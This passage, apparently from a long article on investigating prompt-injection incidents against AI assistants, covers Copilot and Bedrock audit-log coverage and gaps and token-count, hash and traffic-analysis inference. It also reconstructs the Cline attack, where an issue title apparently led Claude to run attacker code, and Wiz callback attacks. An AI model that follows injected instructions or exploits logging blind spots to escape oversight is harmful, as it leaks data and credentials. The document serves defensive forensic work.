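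Investigators turn to detections, such as flags for prompt injection or unusual volumes of use, only at the signal stage. This order is sensible because someone who started from the flags would find only the attacks that a detector had caught, and would have no surrounding activity to help interpret them.

According to TechInformed, investigators following the playbook build the timeline from `CopilotActivity`, a table in Microsoft Sentinel, which collects and searches security logs. The table's documented columns largely repeat the audit record, with some additions such as whether the actor was a regular user, an administrator or the system. Microsoft's documentation appears to be wrong about at least one column, `AgentId`, which it describes as the agent's version number, while the audit schema defines it as the agent's unique identifier. An investigator who groups sessions by that column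 should check what it contains.

`CloudAppEvents`, another table that security teams use to search for Copilot activity, also lacks the text of prompts and responses. Microsoft directs anyone who needs that text to a separate Purview tool.

The full method requires several Microsoft security products, including Sentinel. A company without them can still search the audit log in Purview, but it has to export the results before it can filter them by the resources Copilot accessed.

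TechInformed cautions that a true `JailbreakDetected` value is a potential sign of a jailbreak, not a confirmed attack. It also describes more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as an outlier worth checking, but notes that heavy users, automated workflows and testing can all produce that volume. The volume threshold can also miss an attack, since Dana's session would have counted as one event. How strongly a flag suggests an attack depends on how often it fires on harmless sessions.

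The playbook calls the resources that Copilot referenced the "blast radius" of its activity. This will often overestimate what the response disclosed, since Copilot may open files that it doesn't use. An overestimate is better than an underestimate when deciding whom to warn, but the estimate is safe only if the record lists every file that Copilot opened.

Investigations of Azure AI rely more on alerts. One type fires when credentials appear in a model's response, and investigators following the playbook then look for anyone who listed access keys or changed a deployment within an hour of the alert. A match suggests that someone used the exposed credentials, though it could also be an administrator's routine work. Either way, the company has to replace the credentials. These alerts are unusually informative for metadata because a detector processed the response while the text still existed,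 so they are evidence that the response contained credentials even if nobody kept it.

For agents, the playbook adds searches to identify which are active, which can call outside tools, and which people can use without signing in. If an agent doesn't require sign-in, investigators may be unable to attribute a session to anyone, in which case they could not establish even the claim in the table's first row.

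### The 2025 gap in Copilot's audit records

In July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer at the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file that the audit log didn't list. He discovered this by accident while using Copilot to generate audit records to test a product feature.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account, explains that he could reproduce the fault at will. If a user asked for the answer in a certain form, Copilot summarised the file as usual, but the log did not record the file's name. He found that this worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential files without the log naming them. Korman first saw the fault by accident, so he concluded that ordinary users had been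 triggering it too, and that most companies with Copilot probably had incomplete logs.

Korman describes the resulting log as empty. The heise online news report *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros describes, more exactly, an audit event without the file's name. If that last description is right, a search for Dana's account would still have shown that she used Copilot, but a search for the price list would have found nothing. The ordinary file log would not have shown the access either. Microsoft 365 writes a `FileAccessed` event when a person opens a file in SharePoint, but when Copilot reads the file for that person, the Copilot record is meant to be the only trace.

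Korman discovered the problem on 4 July and immediately reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center. On 7 July, the center changed the status of his report to "reproducing", meaning its staff were trying to confirm the fault. When he returned on 10 July to collect more evidence, Copilot's behaviour had already changed, but the report was still marked "reproducing". He asked what was happening. The center did not answer, but moved the report to "develop", the stage for work on a fix. On 2 August, it told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from the 18th.

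Microsoft classified the flaw as "important" but not "critical", and did not give it a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Its reason was that the fix would reach Copilot automatically, so customers had nothing to install. On a 14 August call, Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers either. This account comes only from Korman, but he quotes Microsoft's replies. After publishing, he learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

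Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for a flaw that stops mattering once it is fixed, but fixing a fault in a log corrects only new records and leaves the old ones wrong. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft went back and added the missing file names. Customers still needed to stop treating their old records as complete, and they could do that only if someone told them about the fault. Korman is right about this, and I think most investigators would agree. His complaint doesn't depend on how often the fault occurred.

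On 22 August, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros published a test of the fix. When Copilot was given a request of the kind that had caused the fault, the audit record now included details of the files it had reviewed. The copy of the conversation in the tester's mailbox also listed the consulted files, apparently a recent addition. The test covered one request in one Copilot application, so it shows that the known trigger no longer worked there, but not that Copilot records every file it opens under every kind of request.

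If a Copilot record from before 18 August 2025 doesn't list a file, that is poor evidence that Copilot didn't open the file. Under default retention, the last of those records expired in mid-February 2026, but companies that pay for longer retention or have exported their logs may still rely on them, for instance in a lawsuit.

The same caution applies to any log. Suppose that the log misses a fraction m of the accesses that really happen, and never lists a file that the assistant did not open. Finding no entry then multiplies the odds that the assistant opened the file by m:

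odds after finding no entry = m × odds before

If investigators thought access was as likely as not, finding no log entry for it lowers the probability from 50% to about 5% when the log misses 5% of accesses, but only to 33% when the log misses half of them. A missing entry is therefore evidence against access, but its strength depends on how often the log misses accesses, which hardly anyone has measured.

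Investigators can estimate m, the share of file reads the log misses, by having the assistant read harmless test files in the same application, with requests worded in different ways. But a test today is weak evidence of how the logging worked a year ago. An attacker may also have chosen wording that hides the access, in which case m for the attack could be far higher than for ordinary use. A second record of the session, such as the file list in the mailbox copy, helps, but Microsoft produces both records, so one fault could affect both.

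### OpenTelemetry and Amazon Bedrock

Companies that build their own assistants have metadata that is better than Copilot's in some respects and worse in others. An OpenTelemetry span covers a single model call, so a trace can preserve the order of events that a Copilot record loses. OpenTelemetry's recommended fields include the provider's identifier for the response, which is useful when asking the provider for its copy. They also include the model the application requested, the model that answered, and the sampling settings that a replay should match.

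The standard fields for a model call include no list of files and no flag for a suspected injection. Investigators have to find the files in the tool spans or in the application's own log. The conversation identifier is present only if the software that writes the spans has it readily available. Without it, investigators may have to group calls into sessions by timestamp, which becomes unreliable when many people use the assistant at once.

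Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that companies use to run language models, has two relevant logs. Model invocation logging saves full requests and responses, but it is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. If it was off, only CloudTrail remains. CloudTrail is the general record of operations in an AWS account, and which model calls it records depends on how the application reached the model. The table combines AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* with its *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, which covers a separate address for calling the models.

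| Operation | In CloudTrail by default | If the company turned on data events |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model call through `bedrock-runtime` | Caller, time, network address, client software, model | Already covered |
| Streamed model call through `bedrock-runtime` | The same, plus a further event with token counts | A second copy of each event |
| Call to a Bedrock agent, or search of a knowledge base | Nothing | An event for the call |
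| Check by a guardrail, AWS's content filter | Nothing | Which kinds of content the filter detected, and whether it intervened |
| Model call through `bedrock-mantle` | Nothing | Caller, time, network address, client software, model, and any labels the application attached |

AWS's example log entry for an ordinary call has an empty response field, and the only detail it gives of the request is the model's name. The entry lists the caller as whichever identity contacted Bedrock. If Dana's company had given its mail assistant one identity for all users, the entry would identify the assistant, not Dana, and investigators would need the application's own log to link the call to her.

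When a model streams its answer, returning it piece by piece, CloudTrail writes one event for the call and another when the answer is complete. Both have the same operation name and caller, so an investigator who counted both would conclude that the assistant had made twice as many calls as it did. The two events have different event types, and the later one includes the identifier of the original request.

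Guardrail events, like Copilot's detection flags, preserve a little information about text that nobody kept. CloudTrail records these events only if the company had turned on data events. If several guardrails checked the same text, the event lists each result but doesn't identify which guardrail produced it.

The `bedrock-mantle` address creates the largest gap. Invocation logging doesn't cover calls through it, and CloudTrail omits them unless the company turns on data events. A company that set up invocation logging and later moved its assistant to this address could therefore have neither text nor metadata from after the move. Even with data events on, a search that filters for Bedrock's usual source name would miss the calls, because AWS records them under a different name. An investigator who finds no model calls on the night of an incident should check which address the assistant used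 before concluding that it was idle.

Log entries can also be misleading. Until 8 July 2024, CloudTrail recorded an error code and message for malformed Bedrock requests. The security company Sysdig noticed that this later changed, so that some failed calls looked like successful ones. Attackers send malformed requests to test whether stolen credentials give them access to a model. An investigator who relied on those entries could have reported that an intruder was using the model when every request had failed.

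## Inferring content from token counts, hashes and timing

Session metadata includes some numbers computed from the missing text, such as token counts, which depend on the text's length, and hashes, which depend on every character. Investigators who have candidate texts, such as the emails in Dana's mailbox, can use these numbers to rule some out and occasionally to confirm one. Without candidates, the numbers are of little use because countless texts have the same length.

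### Subtracting one model call from the next

Because an agent resends its whole history, each request contains the previous request, what the model then wrote, and what the tool returned. For two consecutive calls, k and k+1:

tool result ≈ input tokens(k+1) − input tokens(k) − output tokens(k)

Suppose the mail assistant opened a single email in another session. The metadata shows 4,310 input tokens and 42 output tokens for the first call, and 6,492 input tokens for the second. The tool result was therefore about 6,492 − 4,310 − 42 = 2,140 tokens long.

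Some of those tokens belong to the wrapper of labels and identifiers that the application puts around each tool result. Investigators can measure the wrapper by having the assistant open test emails of known length. If the wrapper takes 8 to 14 tokens, the email had between 2,126 and 2,132. Suppose the assistant could have opened any of three emails, with 905, 2,128 and 2,131 tokens. The calculation rules out the first but can't distinguish between the other two.

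The value of a fit depends on how many other emails would also fit. In a mailbox of 5,000, perhaps ten emails fall within that seven-token range, so the calculation would rule out 99.8% of the mailbox but leave ten candidates, including the hostile email. The evidence is even weaker when a tool returns several emails at once. If Dana had 40 new emails and the log did not identify the three that the assistant read, there would be 9,880 possible sets of three. If their total lengths were spread evenly over a range of 4,000 tokens, about 17 sets would fit.

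When the log identifies the emails, the subtraction can also help determine whether the payload survived the application's processing. In Dana's session, the three emails and their wrapper took up 4,068 − 2,140 − 28 = 1,900 tokens. With the same wrapper as before, that leaves 1,886 to 1,892 tokens of email. If the copies in her mailbox come to 1,889 tokens with the white text and 1,729 without it, the application must have passed the white text to the model, unless something else of about 160 tokens took its place. Such a match is better evidence that the payload entered the context window than a log entry showing a successful read.

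Output token counts also limit what the model could have sent. The price list took up about 2,600 tokens, but the model wrote only 61 when it called `send_mail`. It can't have included the whole list in the message text, so it must have attached the file or sent only a small part of the list.

### What breaks the subtraction

The formula assumes that the application's next request included everything the model wrote and added only the tool result. Hidden reasoning often breaks the first assumption, because providers generally count reasoning as output even if the customer never receives it, and the next request may leave it out. Suppose the model in the single-email session had also generated 600 reasoning tokens, which the application dropped. The log would show 642 output tokens, and the formula would estimate the tool result at 1,540 tokens when it was really 2,140.

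Whether earlier reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, newer Opus and Sonnet models keep it by default. Older Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models keep it while the agent is only receiving tool results, but discard it when the user sends a new message. For those models, the formula can work within one user request and fail between that request and the next.

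Context compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a shorter version, makes the next input smaller than the formula expects. A negative estimate reveals the compaction, but a long tool result can offset the reduction and make the estimate plausible but wrong. Truncation hides differences in length between candidates. If the application cuts every email at 2,000 tokens, emails of 3,000 and 9,000 tokens produce the same count. Several results of exactly the same length suggest such a limit, and investigators should then check whether the payload came before or after the cut.

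When a model requests several tools in one response, the subtraction also gives only the combined length of their results. Parallel conversations cause a different error, because adjacent calls in the log may belong to different conversations. Some applications add tool descriptions partway through a session, and an investigator could mistakenly count those as part of an email.

Investigators also have to count each candidate's tokens with the tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) of the model that ran. If a newer tokenizer produces 5% more tokens, a 2,128-token email becomes a 2,234-token one and falls far outside the range. Investigators therefore need the name of the model that answered. They also need the exact text that the application extracted, since an email's HTML source is usually much longer than its words.

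Investigators can check the method against a known tool result from the same session. If Dana's company still has the version of the price list that the assistant opened, they can compare its length with the 2,600 tokens from the subtraction. If the two agree after allowing for the wrapper, the method is probably sound for the emails too.

### What cached-token counts reveal

Before a model writes anything, it converts the prompt into intermediate numbers. Prompt caching saves the numbers computed from the start of the prompt so that a later request with the same start can reuse them. The provider reports how many tokens each request read from the cache.

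According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, a request can reuse cached tokens only if the entire opening they cover matches that of an earlier request. Anthropic likewise requires identical text and images. A call that read 4,000 tokens from the cache therefore began with the same 4,000 tokens as an earlier request. With Anthropic, the earlier request must have come from the same organisation, because organisations never share a cache.

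An older version of Anthropic's page gives the usage records of two calls about *Pride and Prejudice*. The first call wrote 188,086 tokens to the cache, and the second read 188,086 from it. Each call also had 21 uncached tokens. From the records alone, an investigator could conclude that both calls began with the same very long text, but not that it was a novel.

In the example, Anthropic's `input_tokens` field is 21 for both calls because it leaves out cached tokens. Each prompt's real length is the sum of the tokens written to the cache, the tokens read from it, and the remaining input. OpenTelemetry's field with nearly the same name is supposed to include all three. Investigators need to know which of the two fields their log contains before they subtract token counts.

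A cache hit can confirm that the subtraction is valid. If the second call in the single-email session read all 4,310 tokens of the first from the cache, the application had not compacted or edited the history in between. Hits can also help group calls into sessions when the log has no conversation identifier. A match suggests a shared conversation only if it extends well beyond the tool descriptions and system prompt, since all of the assistant's sessions may start with these.

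A shorter cache match than usual may show roughly where a prompt changed. Anthropic orders the prompt as tools, system prompt and messages, and a change at one level prevents reuse of that level and everything after it. Suppose a developer sets cache points after the tools and after the system prompt. If calls normally reuse both but one call reuses only the tools, something in the system prompt has changed. In an assistant that puts saved memories there, as OpenClaw does, a payload written to memory could have caused the change. A new date in the prompt could also have caused it, as could a user turning on web search, which alters the system prompt on Anthropic's service.

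The cached token count is the minimum length of the opening that two prompts share. The prompts may match for longer than the count, because the provider saves the opening only at certain points. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI reports the exact length up to the matching point. For earlier models, it rounds the length down to a multiple of 128 tokens.

A cache miss is much weaker evidence than a hit, because it doesn't show that the prompt changed. The cache may have expired. Anthropic's lasts five minutes by default, or an hour if the developer pays more, and OpenAI's lasts at least 30 minutes on recent models, with a 12-hour option. Even before the cache expires, a request may reach a machine that doesn't hold the cached data. The prompt may also be too short to cache, since the minimum is 1,024 tokens for recent OpenAI models and between 512 and 4,096 for Claude models.

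OpenAI also warns that someone could submit candidate prompts and use cache hits to learn whether matching content was already cached. An investigator could in theory test a suspected payload the same way, but the cached entry will nearly always have expired by the time anyone suspects an attack, and the test itself can create a new entry.

### Matching a stored hash

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI incidents says that organisations that consider full prompts too sensitive to store can instead keep a hashed copy with the time, user and model, or a redacted copy of the text. It also recommends logging the size of the data that each tool call returned. With that size, investigators could have avoided most of the difficulties with the subtraction, although they would still have had only a length.

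The widely used hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit value, so the chance that two different texts share a value by accident is negligible. If the hash of an email from Dana's mailbox matches the stored hash of a tool result, the tool returned exactly that text. In the single-email session, an investigator could use a stored hash to tell whether the tool returned the email of 2,128 tokens or the one of 2,131.

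Changing one character of a text produces an unrelated hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. A near miss therefore looks the same as a completely wrong guess. A different line ending or an extra space is enough to prevent a match. If the attacker personalised the payload by greeting each victim by name, searching a company's records for the hash of one victim's copy would miss the copies that greet colleagues by other names.

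Hashes are most useful if the application computed one for each email, document or message. A hash of the whole context window can confirm a candidate only if investigators reproduce everything else in the window, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any timestamps. They must also extract the email's text the same way the application did. If the other two emails in Dana's session match their stored hashes and the delivery notice doesn't, the method works and the tool probably returned a different text from the one in the mailbox. If none of the three matches, it is more likely that the investigators processed the emails differently from the application.

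If the application hashed the tool result, a match proves that it retrieved the payload. A match proves that the payload entered the context window only if the application hashed what it finally sent to the model. Neither match shows that the model followed the payload.

Hashing also protects short texts poorly. An ordinary computer can hash millions of likely phrases in seconds and compare them with the log, which could reveal a common request such as Dana's to summarise her new mail. Confirmations such as "yes" and four-digit codes are trivial to guess. Guessing could help investigators, but anyone else with access to the log can use the same method on every short prompt in it.

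A keyed hash combines the text with a secret key, so nobody can test a guess without the key. The company should store the key away from the log and let only a few people use it. When it introduces a new key, it should keep the old one for as long as it keeps the hashes made with it, because investigators need the old key to check candidate texts against those hashes.

### What packet sizes and timing reveal

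Someone who records the encrypted traffic between a user and a model can see the size, direction and time of each packet, but not its contents. Encryption adds a roughly constant amount to each piece of data, so longer pieces still make larger packets. Most services stream a response as the model writes it, so the packet sizes and the pauses between them depend partly on the words.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this pattern gives away the topic of a question. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and put 100 versions of the question to each of 28 commercial models, repeating each version 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing. They scored the classifiers by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really concern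 the topic, recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags, and a score of 100% is perfect. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. (The paper's text puts those 17 above 98%, which its own table doesn't support.)

Later studies covered a wider range of targets. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations from medical and legal applications. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, as well as groups of agents working on shared tasks.

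| Study | What the researchers inferred | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and Bar Or | Whether a question was about one topic | AUPRC of 71.2% to 100%, depending on the model | Traffic from before the providers' fixes |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of ten models answered | 97.7% accuracy | Small models on the researchers' own server |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent | 67.4% from responses alone; guessing gives 16.7% | Model known; prompts new to the classifier |
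| Pouryousef and colleagues | Which of ten tasks a group of agents performed | Up to 90.7% | Every agent used the same small model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The content of the prompt and response | About 70% of the information | Researchers could query the same application beforehand |

These are laboratory figures, and in a real investigation the conversation of interest is rare. If a classifier catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, and there are 10,000 others for each target, then:

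precision = r / (r + 10,000f)

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall. At 50% recall, it remained at 100% for eight of them but fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine. The drop is so sharp because the test set was small. The formula gives a precision of 10.5% for one false alarm among roughly 2,340 ordinary conversations, so the 100% figures seem to mean that there were no false alarms in a set of about that size. A single false alarm would have reduced the precision at 20% recall to about 4%.

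Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the same study, acknowledges that these figures are projections limited by the volume and diversity of the data. It still claims that an eavesdropper could flag conversations with no false alarms, which is more than the data can support.

In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, one prompt in six was an adversarial request, a category closer to prompt injection. The classifier caught 71% of these, and about 66% of its adversarial flags were correct, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the other prompts. With the same error rates, if only one prompt in 10,000 were adversarial, about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. The researchers also sent these requests as the user's own prompts, whereas Dana's prompt was harmless and the payload was in an email.

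Several providers have since made the traffic harder to read. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models it hosts on Azure. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed response. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this padding reduced the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Batching five tokens at a time and inserting dummy packets each had similarly modest effects on that model, though batching worked much better on most of the others.

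Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on Azure a practical threat. This is consistent with a score of 92.9%, because when the target is rare, even a small rise in false alarms makes the flags nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues found less protection in the wider market, with full defences in only one of the seven common ways of deploying a model that they examined.

### Why traffic rarely settles a past incident

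All of these methods require a recording of the individual packets from the time of the attack, which few companies keep. Companies more often keep flow records, which give the start, end and total size of each connection, but those totals lose most of the signal. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, the classifier identified the model 87% of the time from the sizes of the response's separate bursts, but only 23% of the time from its total volume. Accuracy in identifying the kind of prompt fell from 67% to 37% when the classifier had only the total volume.

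Investigators would also need training traffic from the same application as it was on the day of the incident. A later change to the model, the padding or the organisation of the agents can invalidate the classifier. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained a classifier on agents organised one way and tested it on agents organised another way, accuracy on the shared tasks fell from 83% to 52%. Their classifiers also could only return answers from a fixed list. A classifier trained on ten known tasks will assign one of them to a session in which the agent did something else.

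Even a correct answer would usually be too general. An investigator who knew that Dana's session concerned purchasing still couldn't tell a theft from an ordinary summary. Zhang and colleagues try to recover the wording, but they count a recovery as successful if it is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so it could have the wrong file name or address. They also note that different conversations can produce identical traffic, so better software can't always determine which one took place. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) adds that network traffic doesn't identify the process or user behind a session.

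For most incidents, traffic analysis is a poor use of an investigator's time. Ordinary flow records are more useful for establishing that the assistant contacted the model, especially if the company had not turned on logging for those calls.

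## Tracing the attack through effects outside the AI system

A successful attack changes something outside the model, and another system often records the change. For example, the mail server at Dana's company would record that a message with an attachment went to an outside address at 09:14:10. Such records can survive even when the assistant's logs are empty, and an attacker who controls the assistant usually can't alter them.

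Records kept outside the AI system are most useful for dating the attack, because each one narrows the period in which the injection can have happened. A repository host records when someone opened an issue or copied a project. A package registry, from which developers download software, records when each version appeared. A cloud provider's audit log records which key called which service, when, and from what network address. A company's DNS log records which machine looked up which domain name. These records document the planting of the malicious instructions and the effects of the attack, but they don't show the instructions entering the model's context or the model following them.

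### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, the makers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added an agent to their project on GitHub. Whenever someone opened an issue, an automated workflow started Claude, Anthropic's model, to sort and answer it. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), explains that this was dangerous because anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, the workflow copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.

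The triage workflow had few permissions, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. Someone who ran code in the triage workflow could push the legitimate files out of the cache and leave tampered ones in their place. At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly workflow would load the tampered files and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Those credentials could publish ordinary releases as well as nightly ones.

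Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer to that report or to three later messages. He made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within about half an hour. On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. That version installed OpenClaw on the machine of anyone who downloaded it.

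Michael Bargury, who had earlier disclosed the fault in Copilot's audit log, found that the attack started before Khan's post appeared. Cline's advisory credited Khan, which had made it look as if someone had read the post and used the method before Cline finished its repairs. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) worked from GH Archive, a public project that stores GitHub's feed of public events, with the help of an AI security tool called Raptor.

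At 03:39 UTC on 28 January, an account copied the Cline repository. The account's name imitated the name of GitHub's automation, with a lowercase L in place of an i. Twelve minutes later, the account opened issue #8904 with a title instructing the agent to install a package. The package, a modified version of Cline in the account's copy of the repository, would download and run a script when installed. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The issue no longer exists on GitHub, but GH Archive had stored the original title, along with a series of test issues, numbered between #8905 and #8990, that the account opened and closed up to 31 January.

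Issue #8904 was therefore 12 days old when Khan published. Bargury attributes this to the attacker watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan had tested the method on a public copy of Cline, and the title of issue #8904 closely followed his test issues.

Event archives record which account acted, but not who controlled it. Khan used three accounts for his research, and his test commits were hard to tell from an attacker's until he told Bargury which accounts were his. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes an update in which Khan denies testing on Cline's own repository.

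Investigators who merge records from several services should also convert every timestamp to UTC, then look for effects dated before their causes. Bargury dates the issue to 28 January in UTC and 27 January in New York time, which are the same moment. He also puts Cline's advisory at 12:18 am New York time on 17 February, which must be a mistake because it is six hours before the release the advisory describes.

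### Is the injection itself on record?

GH Archive records establish that the injection was planted. It was almost certainly retrieved and entered into Claude's prompt, because the workflow code quoted by Khan started Claude when a new issue was opened and put the issue's title in the prompt. The workflow took the title from the event that started the job, so changing the title to "user error" would not have affected the prompt. The remaining doubt is whether the job ran normally that night.

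The claim that Claude followed the payload is an inference. Neither Bargury nor Khan cites a transcript or log of the job that handled issue #8904, and neither does Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). They also don't cite a reply from Claude on the issue, though GH Archive should have captured any reply as a public comment.

There is a fair amount of indirect evidence. Claude followed a similar payload every time Khan tried one on a mirror of the repository. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed unusually, with a clean-up step that ended without output. Khan recognised this as a trace of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had written and published. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working credentials for publishing Cline, and a week later someone used such a credential.

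The failed jobs suggest that someone had tampered with the cache, but they don't show how that person got in. The failures began three days after issue #8904, and the account had opened other issues in between, so the payload that worked may have been a later one. The theft may even have happened on a night that looked normal, because, according to Khan, the clean-up step fails only when the tampering is faulty.

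The script's contents could have shown whether the attacker built it to poison the cache. Bargury writes that he could not recover the script, but his list of indicators marks it as recovered. He also found that the account's commits contained an address for receiving stolen data, but he dates its use to 26 January, two days before issue #8904. The address shows how the account worked, but it is not evidence that Cline's credentials were sent there.

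The three accounts differ most on whether the attack began with prompt injection. Bargury treats the injection as the established first step. Khan called the triage workflow "the most obvious path" but wrote that it was "unclear" whether it was the way in. The conclusion of the same post, however, calls the case a real-world example of an AI agent as the entry point. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done with an issue title and doesn't mention issue #8904. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, lists the actor as having "reportedly" exploited prompt injection, and the published evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

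| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December: Cline adds the triage workflow | Repository history | Recorded |
| 28 January, 03:51 UTC: an account opens issue #8904 with a payload in the title | GH Archive | Recorded |
| The title enters Claude's context window | The workflow's code | Inferred, with little doubt |
| Claude follows the payload and runs the attacker's code | Khan's tests on a mirror; the later tampering | Inferred; the accounts disagree on how firmly |
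| The attacker poisons the cache | Failed nightly jobs, 31 January to 3 February | Inferred |
| The attacker takes the npm credential from a nightly job | Anonymous email of 10 February; the release itself | Theft certain, route inferred |
| 9 February: Cline removes the workflow | Repository history | Recorded |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC: someone publishes the unauthorised version | npm | Recorded |
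| The same person planted the payload and published the version | No published record links them | Inferred |
| The attacker was a bug hunter, not a criminal | The harmless package; the account's earlier test on another company | Inferred |

Bargury is highly confident about the last row. The day before the attack on Cline, the same account had targeted a New Relic repository that invited bug hunters. That earlier attack used a malicious branch name and no language model. This suggests the account's owner was a bug hunter, but it is weaker evidence about the person who published the package three weeks later, who may have been someone else.

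The log of the triage job would probably have shown whether Claude ran the command. Cline told Khan on 10 February that it was still reviewing past workflow activity, so it may have had the log, but it has not published one. The log might also have lacked detail, since Khan had to turn on debug logging in his mirror to show Claude's tool calls.

### The release on npm

The release is far better documented than the injection. The unauthorised version appeared at 11:26 UTC, and the security company StepSecurity detected it 14 minutes later, according to the AI Incident Database. Cline compared the package with the previous release and found that the program was identical, with the same SHA-256 hash. Only the file describing the package had changed, to give a new version number and install OpenClaw. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the unauthorised one.

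The visible effect came on 17 February, 20 days after issue #8904. An investigator who searched only that day's logs would have found no injection, because the vulnerable workflow had been removed eight days earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) makes a related mistake when it says the unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The actor was using a credential stolen earlier.

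The gap existed because Cline deleted the wrong npm credential on 9 February and left the stolen one active. Rizwan explains that the team checked npm's management page, which showed no active credentials, but that page didn't list the stolen one. On 11 February, Cline told Khan that none of the old credentials still worked. The empty list was misleading, as it was with Copilot's audit log, and Cline now tests whether an old credential has stopped working.

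Cline's search for other unauthorised releases was more convincing because it didn't depend on missing entries. The team matched every version the registries listed for the exposure period to a release it had authorised. For the two extension stores, it looked for each version's tag in the repository and the workflow run that published it. For npm, it downloaded the packages and compared them with the source code file by file. A registry has to list a version before anyone can install it, so this check is unlikely to have missed one published by an attacker unless someone had removed it first.

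### What a callback proves

Attackers who can't see an agent's answers need another way to learn whether their payload worked. They often have the agent contact an internet address that they watch. This request, called a callback, can also leave a trace in the victim's network logs.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks of this kind on honeypots, decoy servers that the cloud security company runs to attract attackers. The targets included LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build or run AI applications. Wiz believes that attackers sent prompts telling the agent to run a system command. If the agent ran it, the server made a DNS lookup for a unique name under the attacker's domain. The attacker could tell from the lookup which target had run the command, even though the agent's reply contained nothing unusual.

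Wiz has no copy of the prompts. It inferred the injection from the lookups and the processes it observed on the servers, and it based its published example of a prompt on known techniques. Its reading of the lookups is uncertain, because Wiz writes that the name encodes the attacker's network address, but the name in its example encodes the target's. An investigator who decodes such a name should check it against both addresses.

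Later steps in the attack left more traces. After a successful callback, the attackers had the server fetch further commands from Pastebin, a public text-sharing site, which kept those commands out of the application's logs. Successful sessions ended with the server mining cryptocurrency. A proxy log could therefore contain timestamped entries for a lookup of a strange domain name, a visit to Pastebin, and a connection to a mining service, in that order. That sequence is strong evidence that an attacker ran commands on the server, but the attacker could have done so without prompt injection.

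In an example from the same study, attackers ran commands on LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different model providers, by exploiting an ordinary software flaw in its feature for testing tools. They installed a miner there too, then deleted its files while it kept running in memory. Restarting that server before copying its memory would have destroyed most of the evidence.

Attackers can also cause the callback without running a command, through server-side request forgery, which tricks a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. The security company GreyNoise observed a campaign that did this by abusing the model download feature of Ollama, a program for running language models. According to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026), the campaign ran from October into January and reached 1,688 attack sessions in 48 hours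 over Christmas. Each successful request would have looked like an AI server contacting an attacker's server, even though no model had followed an injected instruction.

A callback to a unique address proves only that some machine processed that address. The source and timing of the request help to narrow down the cause:

| Possible cause | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The model followed a payload | A request from the agent's server or tool within seconds of a model call, after the agent retrieved an item containing that address |
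| Request forgery | A request from the server itself, with the address in an incoming web request and no model call just before |
| A software flaw that lets attackers run commands | A shell started by the server program, with no matching tool call |
| A mail filter or link preview | A request from the filter's or chat service's network, often before the agent retrieved the item |
| A curious employee or investigator | A request from a workstation, usually after someone noticed the item |

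A DNS lookup is weaker evidence than a full web request because many programs look up a name without connecting to it. The lookup also often goes through a shared DNS server, so records on the attacker's side may not show which machine started it, though the company's own DNS log usually does. The same limits apply when testers plant harmless markers to see whether an exploit still works.

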